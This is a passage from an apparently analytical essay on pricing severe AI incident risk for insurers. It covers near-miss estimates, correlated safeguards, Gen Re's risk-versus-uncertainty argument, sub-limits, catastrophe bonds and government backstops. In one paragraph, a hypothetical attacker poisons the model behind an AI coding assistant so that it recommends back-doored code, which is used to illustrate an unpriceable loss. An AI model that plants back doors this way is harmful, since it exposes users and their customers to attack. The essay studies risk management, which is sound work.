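The analyst now has 56 events to work with instead of none, and estimates 0.02 severe incidents a year. But half of that estimate depends on a judgement that one event had a 1% chance of becoming severe. If the right figure was 10%, the total would be 0.11. Using near misses means the analyst has to estimate how easily smaller incidents escalate, instead of estimating directly how often severe ones happen. Engineers can at least investigate escalation by examining which safeguards were left.

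The chance that an error escalates is harder to estimate when safeguards rely on a shared AI system. Suppose three safeguards remain after an agent's error, and they fail 10%, 20% and 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. But suppose all three rely on the same AI model as the agent, and there is a 2% chance that one flaw disables them together. The chance of escalation is then about 2.1%, which is 21 times what an analyst who assumed independence would estimate.

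Taylor lists several weaknesses in the nuclear method that would also apply to AI. Analysts often had to use generic failure rates because they had none for the particular plant. They omitted external causes such as earthquakes and floods. Changes in reporting rules also made the trend in minor events hard to interpret. Similarly, if AI companies began noticing twice the share of near misses, the estimate would double without any change in the risk.

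Near misses are also less informative about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker who fails may try again in a different way. But they occur every year and engineers can study them for each new AI system, so they are probably the most useful evidence insurers could add. An insurer should find out why the near-miss estimate differs from its scenario model's estimate before averaging the two.

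### The argument that some risks have no price

The reinsurer Gen Re argues that it is a mistake to estimate frequencies for some AI and cyber risks. It uses a distinction, associated with the economist Frank Knight, between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. Its example is two urns, each holding 20 marbles. The first is clear glass and has one amber marble, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and anyone can work out a fair bet. The second is frosted and could hold any mixture of blue and amber. Gen Re thinks the largest AI failures are like the frosted urn, so any figure a model produces for them comes from an assumption.

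Gen Re illustrates this with an invented insurer that has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 200 customers a year have ordinary incidents costing $250,000 each, or $50 million in total, which the insurer can price from its own record. In the example, 4,000 customers also use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden back door. Gen Re says no insurer has a record of such an event, so nobody can estimate its probability. The insurer can calculate only the most it could lose, which is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion.

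The insurer can reduce that maximum to $400 million, whatever the event's probability, by adding a sub-limit of $100,000 per customer for losses from a shared software source. That is about 267% of a year's premiums. Many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying at around 300%, so the event and a year's ordinary claims would together stay within that limit. The calculation depends on an accurate list of which customers use which provider. Without one, the insurer would have to assume that all 10,000 customers could be affected, and the maximum would be $1 billion.

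An insurer that sells this cover takes a position on the probability through the price it charges. If it charges $4 million a year for a possible loss of $400 million, it will lose money in the long run unless the event happens less than once in 100 years on average. Gen Re is right that a precise-looking rate can be just an assumption, as the AI calculation above shows, but an insurer that refuses to estimate the rate leaves the one implied by its price unexamined.

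Combining the two approaches works better than using either alone. The table applies the estimates from the AI calculation to Gen Re's example and shows the expected annual loss as a share of premiums in brackets.

| Estimated annual rate | Expected loss with full limits | Expected loss with the sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.017 (no event) | $138m (92%) | $7m (5%) |
| 0.086 (one event) | $690m (460%) | $34m (23%) |

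The insurer can't choose a sensible price with full limits, because losses would use up almost all its premiums even at the lower estimate. The two estimates still differ by a factor of five with the sub-limit, but the insurer could survive being wrong. It can therefore use estimates this poor only when the contract already limits the loss.

The objection is strongest for events that no scenario includes. Trout's review of insurers' history finds that they have usually coped with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure well, such as reactor accidents, and failed badly with dangers they hadn't considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, in effect assuming a rate of zero. Credibility weighting could not have corrected that rate, because insurers had no modelled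 rate or relevant losses to combine.

Trout's evidence for the dangers insurers did know about is weaker than it looks. It consists largely of insurers' profits, but an insurer that charges far too little for a rare disaster will be profitable until the disaster happens. Exclusions and sub-limits also meant that insurers did not bear some of the largest losses.

### Matching the estimate to the decision

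Ordinary AI failures are the easiest to price. Suppose an insurer has 200 similar claims a year and gives each year half the weight of the year after it. If the underlying rate is steady, the estimate has a standard error of only about 4%, so discounting old data does little damage to its precision. A trend causes larger errors. If claims double every year, the weighted average will be a third below the latest year's figure and two-thirds below next year's. The insurer therefore also needs to estimate the trend or adjust for how much each customer uses AI. These are familiar problems, and a few months of new claims will show whether the insurer has solved them.

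Capital decisions need a less precise estimate of the rate than pricing does. Suppose an insurer must be able to survive any loss with at least a 0.5% annual chance. The AI calculation gives estimates of 1.7% and 8.6%, both above that limit, so the insurer should hold enough capital for the full $400 million in either case, even though the two estimates imply very different prices. A scenario with a reliable maximum loss is more useful here than a better estimate of the rate, unless the estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit.

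Publicly stating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires the most precise estimate and has the least evidence to support it. After one event, the posterior in the AI calculation has a 90% range from about once in 140 years to once in 4 years. That range assumes that the scenario model included the right events and that the analyst chose a suitable prior and discount. Regulators would learn more from seeing the whole range, and how it changes under other assumptions, than from a single figure of 8.6%, which would hide this uncertainty.

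The GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission similar advice. It concluded that the commission was making reasonable use of accident models but shouldn't base its decisions mainly on their estimates, because there had been so few real accidents. It recommended using the models alongside traditional engineering methods. Even when a model's estimate of the overall rate is doubtful, it can show which safeguard matters most or which of two designs is safer, since some of the errors affect both designs equally. An AI developer could use a scenario model in the same way.

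### When the estimate is unusable

If an insurer can't find a usable rate, it can refuse the risk, share it or pass it on. Lloyd's of London, for example, requires cyber-attack policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. An exclusion fully protects the insurer from the excluded losses, but leaves them with the customer or the victims.

Pools let insurers share a loss that would be too large for any one of them. Trout would go further and require the leading AI developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they owned together. Such an insurer could draw on the developers' engineers and would have a strong reason to study the causes of accidents. But it would still have very few losses to estimate a frequency from. Because its members use similar methods, one flaw could also affect several of them at once.

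Catastrophe bonds pass risk to investors, who lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose such bonds for AI and assume an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would receive another four to six times that for taking an uncertain risk, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could get $350 million to $500 million of cover.

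Reti and Weil give no calculation for the 2%. They suggest that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers assume. But a bond's price is as hard to interpret as a nuclear insurance premium. A payment of 12% a year is consistent with an expected loss of 2% if investors want five times the expected loss as extra compensation, or 4% if they want twice the expected loss.

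Governments can cover losses beyond what private insurers will accept. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers provided $60 million of cover for each nuclear accident, and the US government provided another $500 million at low rates. Wood argues that Congress had assumed private insurers were overestimating the danger, and that Three Mile Island cast doubt on that assumption. To charge AI developers a fair price for similar protection, a government would need an estimate of the annual frequency of severe AI incidents, which insurers don't have either.
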